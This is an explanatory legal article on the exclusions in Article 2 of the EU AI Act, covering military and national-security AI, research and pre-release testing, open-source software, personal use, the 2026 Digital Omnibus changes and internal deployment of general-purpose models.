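# Military, national-security, research, open-source and personal-use exclusions from the EU AI Act

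## What the AI Act covers and what Article 2 takes out

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 2 sets the Act's scope by listing whom it covers, from AI developers to the businesses and public bodies that use their products, and then excluding certain systems, activities and people. The exclusions concern military, defence and national-security AI, some foreign police and judicial cooperation, scientific research, testing before release, much open-source software, and private individuals' personal use. Because of these exclusions, Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, doubt that the Act deserves to be called a uniform law for every sector.

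The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 5 bans the practices in the highest risk category. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to fill a recognition database, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Most of the Act's duties apply to the next category, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. Article 50 adds lighter transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes.

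The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently, in a separate chapter from the systems built on them. Providers must document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, which means large-scale dangers such as help with chemical or biological attacks. It presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

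The only duty for everything else is a general one to support staff's AI literacy. According to the European Commission's service desk, the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group. An exclusion therefore matters only for the minority of systems, and the few models, that would otherwise be subject to further duties.

### Which acts trigger duties, and for whom

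The Act's duties apply to placing AI systems or general-purpose models on the market, putting systems into service, and using them. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include supply through online access, downloads and physical copies. Putting into service means supplying a system in the EU for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use. The Act does not define use, but the Commission interprets it broadly as any deployment after a system has been placed on the market or put into service, and includes misuse when interpreting the bans.

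Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity.

The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act use the example of a company that develops a CV-screening tool and sells it to a bank. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Filtering job applications is an Annex III use, so once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to assess the tool against them and register it before sale. The bank will have to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If the bank rejects an applicant based on the tool's output, the applicant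 can ask for an explanation. The recruiter who operates the tool has no separate duties, because the bank decides whether to use it. If the bank had built the tool in-house, it would be both provider and deployer, because it would have put the tool into service itself. The Act also applies to a company based outside the EU if it sells the tool in the EU, or if the tool runs abroad and recruiters in the EU use its output.

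The Act defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, so somebody becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market. This is the background to a dispute, open since July 2026, over whether the Act covers powerful models that their developers are still testing.

### The six exclusions

The table follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the education-law site Eduverse reproduces in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The last column also draws on the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) and the Commission's guidelines.

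| Paragraph | What falls outside the Act | Condition | What ends the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(3) | AI systems for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them | The supply or use of the system serves those purposes exclusively. If nobody supplies the system in the EU, the use of its output there must do so | Use for another purpose, such as policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily; supply for mixed purposes |
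| 2(4) | Use of AI systems by foreign public authorities and international organisations | The use falls within police or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, with adequate safeguards for fundamental rights | Inadequate safeguards; use outside the cooperation |
| 2(6) | AI systems and models for scientific research, with their output | Scientific research and development is the sole purpose, both in development and in service | Any other purpose, such as a commercial release |
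| 2(8) | Research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models | The activity comes before placing on the market or putting into service | Placing on the market or putting into service. Testing in real-world conditions never qualifies |
| 2(10) | The duties of deployers who are private individuals | The activity is purely personal and non-professional | Professional or business use; in the Commission's view, also crime |
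| 2(12) | AI systems under free and open-source licences | The system is not high-risk and does not fall under Article 5 or Article 50 | Placing on the market or putting into service as a high-risk system, or as one that falls under Article 5 or 50 |

Article 2(4) exists because the Act otherwise covers foreign bodies whose AI output is used in the EU. Recital 22, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to the partners with whom European authorities exchange information and evidence. The authorities that supervise AI in policing and justice judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the European bodies that receive the output remain accountable for using it lawfully.

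The exclusions have different criteria. Articles 2(3) and 2(6) depend on purpose, Article 2(8) on the stage of development, Article 2(12) on the licence, Article 2(10) on the person using the system, and Article 2(4) on both the user and the agreement the user acts under. The same software can therefore move in and out of the Act's scope without any change to its code.

Article 2(8) exempts the company's training and laboratory testing of the CV tool until the first sale. If a university had built the tool solely to study bias in hiring, Article 2(6) would exempt it until somebody used it to hire. An open-source licence would not exempt the company's tool, because Article 2(12) does not exempt high-risk systems, and a tool for sorting real applicants is high-risk. Someone who runs the tool at home on a friend's CV, as a favour, has no deployer's duties, but the company keeps all of its own.

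The Act still covers most mixed cases, because Article 2(3) requires an exclusive purpose, Article 2(6) a sole purpose, and Article 2(10) a purely personal activity. Article 2(6) also excludes only systems developed specifically for research, so a commercial system that a laboratory buys for its experiments is still covered. The European Commission's short summary is imprecise in describing the security exclusion as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes, since the exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on the purpose for which a system is supplied or used. An intelligence service's use of an ordinary commercial product can therefore fall outside the Act.

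Only Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention AI models; the other four paragraphs refer to AI systems. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model therefore cannot rely on Article 2(12) to exempt the model itself, and must rely on a narrower exemption in the Act's rules for models.

The Commission favours a narrow reading of these exclusions, according to the summary in eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, but its guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say. Activities excluded from the AI Act can still be subject to other laws. Researchers who rely on Article 2(8), for instance, must still comply with data-protection rules and any other EU law that applies to their work.

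### Exclusions and exceptions

An exclusion takes a system, activity or person out of the Act, while an exception lifts one ban or duty and leaves the rest in place. Critics often confuse the two, most harmfully when discussing live facial recognition.

Article 5 bans police from using AI to identify people at a distance, in real time, in publicly accessible spaces. The ban has exceptions for finding missing persons and the victims of certain crimes, for preventing a threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects of 16 kinds of serious crime. A member state must first pass a law that allows such use. Before using an exception, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours, but they must delete everything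 they collected if it is refused. They must also notify the market surveillance and data-protection authorities of each use.

An intelligence agency might run the same software on the same cameras to gather intelligence. The European Commission's guidelines give nearly this example and place the use outside the Act, even if the agency has hired a private operator to do the work, so none of the conditions above applies. The company that sells the software to both the police and the agency is still a provider with duties under the Act, because it supplies the system for mixed purposes.

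A national parliament that opposes police facial recognition can decline to pass the law that would allow it, which leaves the AI Act's ban fully in force. Bringing the country's intelligence service under the Act would instead require an amendment to Article 2, and the EU treaties are an obstacle to that because they leave national security to the member states.

Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use can avoid high-risk status if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exception. The provider decides whether the exception applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Article 2 contains no comparable filing requirement. Whoever relies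 on an exclusion first decides for themselves whether it applies, and a regulator may never learn of that decision.

### The 2026 amendment and what applies now

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of any of the six exclusions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes line by line. In Article 2, the Omnibus changed only paragraphs 2 and 7 and added paragraph 13. The change to paragraph 7 mainly updates its data protection references.

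The other two changes concern products. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in products with their own safety regimes, such as aircraft, and the amendment added machinery to that group. Equivalent requirements are due to be added to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Article 2(13) lets the Commission reduce particular high-risk requirements where product law already protects people at least as well. Both provisions reduce manufacturers' obligations under the Act but, unlike the six exclusions, rely on another law to provide the protection instead.

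Still, the amendment changed how two of the exclusions work in practice. The open-source exclusion in Article 2(12) doesn't cover systems banned under Article 5, so each new ban narrows it. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers both tools made for this purpose and systems that readily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, which can include open-source image generators. The research and testing exclusion in Article 2(8) never covered trials in real-world conditions, but the Act has a supervised route for them. Parliament and Council extended that route from Annex III uses to high-risk AI in products. Each member state chooses whether to open it to products with their own safety regimes.

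The Act applies in stages. Article 2 and the first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The amendment also put it in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date of 2 August 2026, but older generative systems got four extra months to start marking their output.

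The high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, twelve months later than planned. Until then, whether an exclusion shields a system from the high-risk duties matters mostly for planning, and for some systems this will remain true for longer. For example, a CV-screening tool that reaches the market before December 2027 will come under those duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the tool is meant for public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change.

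## Military, defence and national security

The exclusion already exempts military, defence and national-security AI from bans that have applied since February 2025. The three subparagraphs of Article 2(3) set out its limits.

### The text of Article 2(3)

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. A state can therefore give an intelligence task to a contractor without bringing the task under the Act.

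The next subparagraph excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as their supply or use serves only the armed forces, defence or national security. "In so far" means that the Act can cover some uses of a system and not others. For example, it does not cover an army's use of a translation tool to read intercepted messages, but it does cover a court's use of the same tool. The exclusion applies to systems used "with or without modification", so it can include ordinary commercial products. It also applies regardless of the type of entity, so a private firm that runs software for an army can rely on it, while a defence ministry that uses AI to sort applications for clerical jobs probably cannot.

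The last subparagraph of Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that nobody supplies in the EU, provided that their output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Without this exclusion, an allied army's analysis software could come under the Act as soon as a European headquarters relied on its results.

Neither of these subparagraphs mentions models, so a company that sells a general-purpose model across the EU still has duties for that model even if its largest customer is a defence ministry. The law is less clear about a model built for one ministry alone, whose developer would probably have to rely on the general reservation about national powers.

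### How national security entered the text

The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In November 2021 Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws. It proposed also excluding systems "exclusively developed or used for national security purposes", as the digital-rights network European Digital Rights reported in EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*. The presidency's progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), justifies the change in one sentence: national security remains each member state's sole responsibility under Article 4(2). (The report cites the wrong treaty. The provision is in the Treaty on European Union.)

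According to a note by the Council of the EU (2024), EU governments unanimously adopted their common position in December 2022. The position explicitly excluded military, defence and national-security AI. The present wording dates from the last stage of the talks with Parliament. It also omits the word "developed", which appeared in the early drafts. The exclusion therefore stops applying to software built for an army when a police force adopts it, and starts applying to civilian software when an army adopts it.

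Recital 24 of the EU AI Act bases the exclusion of military and defence AI on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and on the public international law that governs defence policy, which it describes as the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. It bases the national security exclusion on the same article, the operational needs of the security services, and the national rules that already apply to them.

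The argument from international law is persuasive for warfare, because the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a conformity assessment would not settle whether an attack was lawful. The argument does not extend to domestic surveillance by intelligence services, where the case for exclusion depends on the treaty and on national rules, which vary. The Slovenian group Danes je nov dan argues in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) that the treaty does not require a complete exclusion, since states must still respect general principles such as proportionality. The Court of Justice has also held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by acting to protect national security. Article 4(2) explains why governments wanted the exclusion, but it does not show that the exclusion had to be this wide.

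### When an intelligence service shares its software

Suppose a company develops face-recognition software and sells it only to an intelligence service that wants to spot foreign agents on street cameras. The Act does not apply to the sale, because the sale is exclusively for national security, so the company has no provider's duties. The Act also does not apply to the service's own use of the software.

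A year later the service lends the software to the police, who are looking for a burglar. The Act now applies, even if the loan lasts only a weekend, because Recital 24 covers temporary changes of purpose. The police must ensure that the system complies, and the European Commission expects them to check this before they use it. If they search live images from public places, they break the Article 5 ban, since burglary is not among the serious crimes for which a state may allow such searches. If they search recordings afterwards, the system is high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

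Many high-risk duties depend on the provider's testing and technical documentation, which the Act never required from this company. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The police would probably take on those duties and have to document software whose code they may never have seen.

The service might instead keep the software and give the police only a name. If it ran the search at their request, the purpose was law enforcement and the Act applies. If it found the name in its own intelligence work, it used the system exclusively for national security, and Article 2(3) has no separate test for how the output is used afterwards. Article 2(3) does have such a test for systems operated abroad, so police use of a match from a foreign system could bring that system under the Act, unless the exclusion for international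 police cooperation applied.

Once a company that supplies an AI system to an intelligence service also offers it to police forces, the company has a provider's duties under the AI Act. The European Commission calls such a system "dual-use". The intelligence service can keep using it as before.

The loan is the hardest step to supervise because it takes place between two public bodies, one of which works in secret, and under Article 2 neither has to tell a regulator about it.

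### Does the exclusion conflict with the Court's case law?

The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) arguably contradicts earlier rulings of the Court of Justice. Her argument has four premises:

1. The Court interprets any departure from EU law on security grounds strictly.
2. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned national laws requiring telecoms companies to retain customer data, the Court confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. When a state imposes obligations on private firms in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies (paragraphs 102–104).
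3. Article 2(3) applies regardless of the type of entity, so it also excludes activities that involve private firms.
4. The Court's case law is part of EU primary law, which overrides a regulation such as the AI Act.

If she is right, the Court could narrow the exclusion when a suitable case reaches it.

The difficulty is in moving from the second premise to the fourth. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court decided how far existing EU legislation on electronic communications reached. That legislation already regulated telecoms companies, and states were ordering those companies to do something it restricted. A company that chooses to sell software to an intelligence service is in a different position, because Parliament and Council have expressly left that sale outside the AI Act. A ruling on the scope of one law limits what legislators may write into another only if it rests on the treaties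 or on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) lists as an open question whether rulings rooted in electronic communications extend to AI, although Prabu and Wisniak both work for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaigned against the exclusion.

The first premise is better supported, and it may be enough to make a difference. The Court could interpret "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly without striking anything down. Contractors doing genuine national-security work would stay outside the Act, but a state could not exempt other work just by labelling it national security. In *Automating Authority*, Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, also expects the question to reach the Court.

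### National security and public security

In paragraph 135 of the same judgment, the Court defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. The European Commission uses this definition in its guidelines on the AI Act and adds, from other judgments, that road safety and the administration of justice are not national security.

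Public security, which the Act treats as a police matter, is defined much like national security. As Vogiatzoglou points out, EU law describes it as involving a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, such as the functioning of institutions or the survival of the population. The Court distinguishes the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat and by the specific circumstances (paragraphs 136–137). A threat to national security is grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crime. In a later judgment, *SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland*, the Court required "sufficiently concrete circumstances" before a state could rely on a threat to national security to justify indiscriminate data retention.

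A judge can apply this test to a particular past operation more easily than a company can use it to decide whether its product needs to comply. Vogiatzoglou notes that nobody placing a system on the market can establish when a foreseeable threat will become a general one. ECNL had similarly argued during the negotiations that a developer cannot tell whether a customer will use a system to investigate organised drug crime or a bomb threat.

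Terrorism can be a matter of either national security, which the Act excludes, or law enforcement, which it covers. The Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security, but Article 5 lists terrorist attacks among the grounds on which police may use live face recognition. Statewatch concludes that the Act would not apply to police using AI for national-security purposes. The European Commission agrees that the purpose determines whether the Act applies, but says the Act covers all use of AI to prevent or investigate crime or to protect public security. It also treats EU security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, as covered.

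The difference between the two positions would matter if a police force scanned faces at a demonstration and cited national-security concerns. Under the Court's test, the force would need evidence of a specific and serious threat, not just a general fear of disorder. Without that evidence, the scanning would count as law enforcement.

### What civil society asked for

ECNL opposed the national-security exclusion soon after Slovenia proposed it. In EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022), ECNL asked lawmakers to delete the reference to national security and to clarify what "military purposes" meant. Seven other organisations, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, endorsed the proposals. ECNL mainly worried that governments could revive practices banned under Article 5 by relabelling them as national security.

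ECNL's chief example was Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group. ECNL described it as technology developed exclusively for national security that governments then used for law enforcement and abused to spy on ministers, journalists and dissidents. *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, an open letter drafted by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, the European Civic Forum and ECNL (2023), also cited Pegasus. The dozens of organisations that signed it accepted that national security can sometimes justify restricting fundamental rights, but they wanted authorities to assess each exception case by case, under the Charter and the Court's case law, and effective remedies for people wronged by the use of such systems.

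Pegasus is good evidence that governments stretch the idea of national security. It is weaker evidence against the wording of Article 2(3), because the Act would cover police use of a comparable AI system as a change of purpose. Finding out about such use is the harder problem, and a better definition would not solve it.

The campaign failed, and the final text drew harsh criticism. In 2024, Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* reported ECNL's assessment that governments could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights called the exclusion a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for countries and companies. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, was also disappointed about biometric surveillance and blamed the governments for weakening the bans. She still defended the Act, arguing that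 without it the EU would have no way to hold the AI industry accountable.

Since then some campaigners have turned to national law. In November 2025 Danes je nov dan called on the Slovenian government, whose presidency had proposed the exclusion four years earlier, to adopt a protocol that narrowly defines the use of AI for national security. The group also wants a public register of all public-sector AI systems, including those used for national security, and a way to suspend a system immediately if it violates fundamental rights. Article 2(3) does not prevent states from adopting such measures, but the governments most likely to abuse the exclusion are the least likely to do so.

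Governments have sometimes cited national security in matters far removed from any real threat. Prabu and Wisniak describe a Spanish system called BOSCO, which decides who gets help with electricity bills. When the organisation Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused on national-security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for withholding a welfare algorithm from its equality commissioner. Both disputes were about access to information, and both systems predate the Act. Prabu and Wisniak also discuss Hungary's use of face recognition against Pride participants, but the Hungarian government had not invoked the exclusion there.

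### What still binds the states

Excluded AI remains subject to other law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the directive on police data also exclude national security, but the Court's distinction between governmental and private activity applies more directly to them than to the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou explains that only purely governmental processing is exempt. If an intelligence service feeds its system with data that an internet provider or the police first collected, EU data-protection law and the Charter apply. Modern surveillance relies heavily on data from private companies, so these laws cover much of it.

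The protection ends when a service works alone with data it gathered itself. The Charter generally does not apply then either, because it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. Data-protection law also does not cover a system that processes no personal data, such as one that steers a drone by terrain. Under the recital reproduced in Prighter's *Out of Scope*, the GDPR does not apply when member states process personal data for the EU's common foreign and security policy. Even where data-protection law applies, it regulates the handling of personal data and does not replace the AI Act's product requirements.

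The European Convention on Human Rights reaches further, because it binds every EU member state and has no exclusion for national security. According to Statewatch, the European Court of Human Rights requires a high level of justification for face recognition in public places. But the Convention binds states, not the companies that sell them software. People also usually bring complaints after the harm, which is difficult if they never learn that a secret service identified them.

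The Council of Europe, the separate human-rights organisation behind that Convention, has also produced a treaty on AI, in which governments secured a similar exclusion. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), ECNL and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had objected to both sets of negotiations and asked for risk and impact assessments before and during the use of military and national-security AI. The treaty instead refers to states' existing human-rights obligations. Vogiatzoglou finds its exclusion especially hard to justify because the older Convention works without one.

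### The 2026 debate on military AI

Campaigners want limits on security AI, but some defence analysts worry that Europe is adopting it too slowly. In *Europeanising NATO*, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that European allies must be able to use AI, including advanced models, in defence without the United States, and should deploy it faster. It describes adoption across European NATO countries as uneven and sees a growing divide over rules, with the United States prioritising speed and European governments concentrating on safe, transparent and accountable use. ICDS wants faster deployment to be "coherent and safe", which is compatible with safeguards. Article 2(3) leaves each state to decide what those safeguards should be.

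A dispute in the United States raised the question of whether suppliers could limit how the military uses their AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) argues that a European developer in the same position could rely only on its contract, because the exclusion in Article 2(3) leaves no AI regulator to turn to. That is true, but removing the exclusion would help such a developer less than this suggests, because the Act does not give suppliers a general right to refuse a customer's lawful use.

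Greater military demand could also change who uses the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou predicted in 2024 that the exclusion might matter little in practice, because security agencies depend on commercial suppliers, who might not find it profitable to build a separate product for national security alone. If European governments spend more on their own AI, that market becomes more attractive, and more companies could build systems that never come under the Act.

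## Scientific research and testing before release

Researchers can rely on two exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes AI built and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes work on any AI system or model before its release, even if the developer plans to sell it.

### What the exclusions require

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI tools, along with their output, if they are both built and used for the "sole purpose" of science. The exclusion has no time limit, so a laboratory can keep using such a tool for years.

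The exclusion in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act applies regardless of purpose, and Recital 25 confirms that it includes product-oriented work. The exclusion ends when a system or model is released, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

The definition of general-purpose AI models in Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so the duties for general-purpose models do not apply to them. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, a condition that the article does not contain.

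Recital 109 exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from the model duties. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that "develop or use" is broader than Article 2(6), which requires both. Read literally, the recital would exempt a commercial model as soon as somebody used it for science. Pistillo concludes that Article 2(6) prevails because, under the Court of Justice's case law, a recital cannot override the provisions of the law it introduces.

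### A university project in three steps

Suppose a university team trains a model to spot early signs of lung disease on X-rays, using some stored images for training and others for testing. Article 2(8) exempts all of this work from the Act. It stops applying when the team starts using the finished tool in further studies, because that use amounts to putting the tool into service. If the team built the model purely for science, Article 2(6) applies both before and after that point. If a medical-device company is a partner and plans to sell the tool, science is no longer the sole purpose and the team has only Article 2(8). In either case, data-protection law applies to the patients' images.

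The team then publishes a paper and uploads the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to a public repository. The upload probably creates no duties under the Act, even though Article 2(6) does not mention placing on the market and the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends at that point. The high-risk duties apply to AI systems, and weights that can only read X-rays are neither a system nor a general-purpose model. If the team adds a web page where visitors can submit an X-ray and receive a diagnosis, it is offering a system, and the high-risk duties may apply.

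According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list uploading to a public repository as an example of placing on the market. A university that uploaded such a model would therefore have to document it and respect copyright law, but only if it acted in the course of a commercial activity.

Finally, a hospital tries out the X-ray tool on its patients. Article 2(8) does not cover this pilot, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions from its exemption. Article 2(6) has no such limit, so the team could argue that the pilot is exempt as purely scientific research. The argument is plausible if the tool runs in the background and researchers later compare its results with the doctors' diagnoses. It is much weaker if doctors act on the tool's results, because the tool is then also used to treat patients.

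If Article 2(6) does not apply and the tool needs an outside assessment as a medical device, it is high-risk. Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, lets the team test such a tool under a plan that sets out the method, population, duration and monitoring. Under Article 61, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the team must get patients' documented informed consent and tell them how to have the tool's predictions reversed or disregarded. The team could instead run the pilot in a regulatory sandbox, a test programme supervised by an authority. The rule that makes such products high-risk does not apply until August 2028, so until then medical-device and data-protection law will probably constrain the pilot more than the AI Act.

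### Does publishing a model end the protection?

Major machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models with their papers. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that this practice can cause researchers to lose the Act's research exemptions. A free download can count as placing on the market, and it is unclear whether an upload is part of the research. They cite the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines research as systematic investigation, and accept that a researcher can investigate something without uploading anything. They also warn that publication could bring the rest of a project under the Act too early, even at a company that meant to comply before launching its product.

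The duties would be heavy for a small team. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, which for researchers would mean maintaining it after publication. The provider must also document its design choices and data, and plan for failures. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for breaking a ban, and universities can be fined too. Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first. They expect the damage to come from university lawyers who advise against publishing. They think the Act is more than 50% likely to influence research, but this is a guess based on the GDPR's effect on medical and data research.

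Wernick and Meding draw on Finck (2025), who considers the scientific exclusion precarious in practice and wants the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation.

A university could argue that it places nothing on the market because it does not engage in commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, this depends on how regularly the organisation supplies products, the type of product and the organisation's intentions, assessed case by case. Non-profit organisations can act commercially, but occasional supply by charities or hobbyists normally does not count as commercial. Wernick and Meding favour a broader reading that includes professional activity in general, because the Act protects fundamental rights, public authorities can be providers, and many high-risk uses are in public administration. In their view, a narrow reading would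 let public bodies escape the Act and defeat its purpose.

That answer leaves out putting into service, which does not require commercial activity. A ministry that builds and uses its own system to detect benefit fraud is a provider, however narrowly a court reads "commercial". A court could therefore leave a university's one-off upload outside the Act without exempting public authorities. The university's case would be weaker if it regularly released models with a corporate sponsor. In later work that Wernick and Meding cite, Finck finds commercial activity hard to assess in collaborations between different kinds of organisation.

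Researchers could also invoke the freedom of science, which the EU Charter protects. Under Recital 25, the Act should respect that freedom, so the fact that the Act does not mention publication need not mean that it applies. Wernick and Meding reply that the legislators protected science through specific exclusions, which do not cover publication. Their argument is weaker than they suggest, because the Charter ranks above the Act and a court would have to consider it when deciding how far those exclusions extend.

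Another objection is that product-safety law regulates finished products, while researchers publish unfinished work. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights and that an AI system may keep changing after release, so nobody can say when it is finished. They are right that researchers cannot rely much on this objection, because a model that anyone can download and run can do harm whether or not its authors consider it finished.

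Wernick and Meding also consider the view that the law should restrict some research. They agree that researchers should not publish some systems, but argue that duties written for manufacturers are a poor way to identify which ones are dangerous.

For now, they suggest that researchers publish weights instead of complete systems, or state that a system is intended only for scientific research. The provider's stated purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk, and the duties can pass to someone who later repurposes it. But such a disclaimer will not help if the system poses obvious risks, and an open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk system.

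Researchers who study banned AI have even less freedom. Article 2(6) exempts only systems built specifically for science, so a team that examines somebody else's banned system could be liable as its deployer. The risk depends on what the ban covers. For example, the ban on inferring employees' emotions applies to the workplace, so testing emotion-inference software on volunteers in a laboratory would probably not break it.

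### When companies call product work science

A broad research exclusion would also help companies that label product development as science. Wernick and Meding report that Colonna (2023) warns against letting commercial developers avoid a provider's duties in this way, and they agree. She also observes that researchers who work with private companies often cannot foresee when their project will become product development. Corporate research units are a borderline case, and one commentator cited by Wernick and Meding accepts that some of Google Health's work could count as scientific research.

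The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also separates scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, building a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would count as scientific research, as would examining a model's inner workings. Work that improves a company's models or training methods would be product-oriented.

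Finck compares the Act with the GDPR, which suggests a broader definition of scientific research. The GDPR's recitals include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, which would cover much of what AI companies do. Recital 25 of the AI Act supports Pistillo's narrower reading, because it mentions product-oriented research separately. Even under the GDPR's definition, a company could not use Article 2(6) for a system that also served to improve its products, because scientific research would not be the system's sole purpose.

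### Models that companies use only in-house

AI companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Companies also use such models to develop new ones. California's law on advanced AI expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act does not mention internal deployment.

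Pistillo finds four possible ways to bring it within the Act under Article 2(1):

- Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company would do this by giving an in-house coding system to staff in its Paris office.
- Placing on the market requires a commercial activity, which another EU regulation defines as including use in a trader's own business. Pistillo himself doubts that the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" stretches this far.
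- The Act covers deployers in the EU, and a company that uses its own system fits the definition of a deployer.
- The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. An American company might run an automated AI researcher at home and send the results to its European staff.

The argument from own use is the strongest because the Act expressly mentions own use, but the argument works only for AI systems. The duties on general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before that point.

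Pistillo replies that companies usually build a model into a system that can run code or search files before using it. Under Recital 97, a provider that puts its own model into service as part of its own system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. He adds that the opposite reading would strangely make the Act cover in-house systems built on weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

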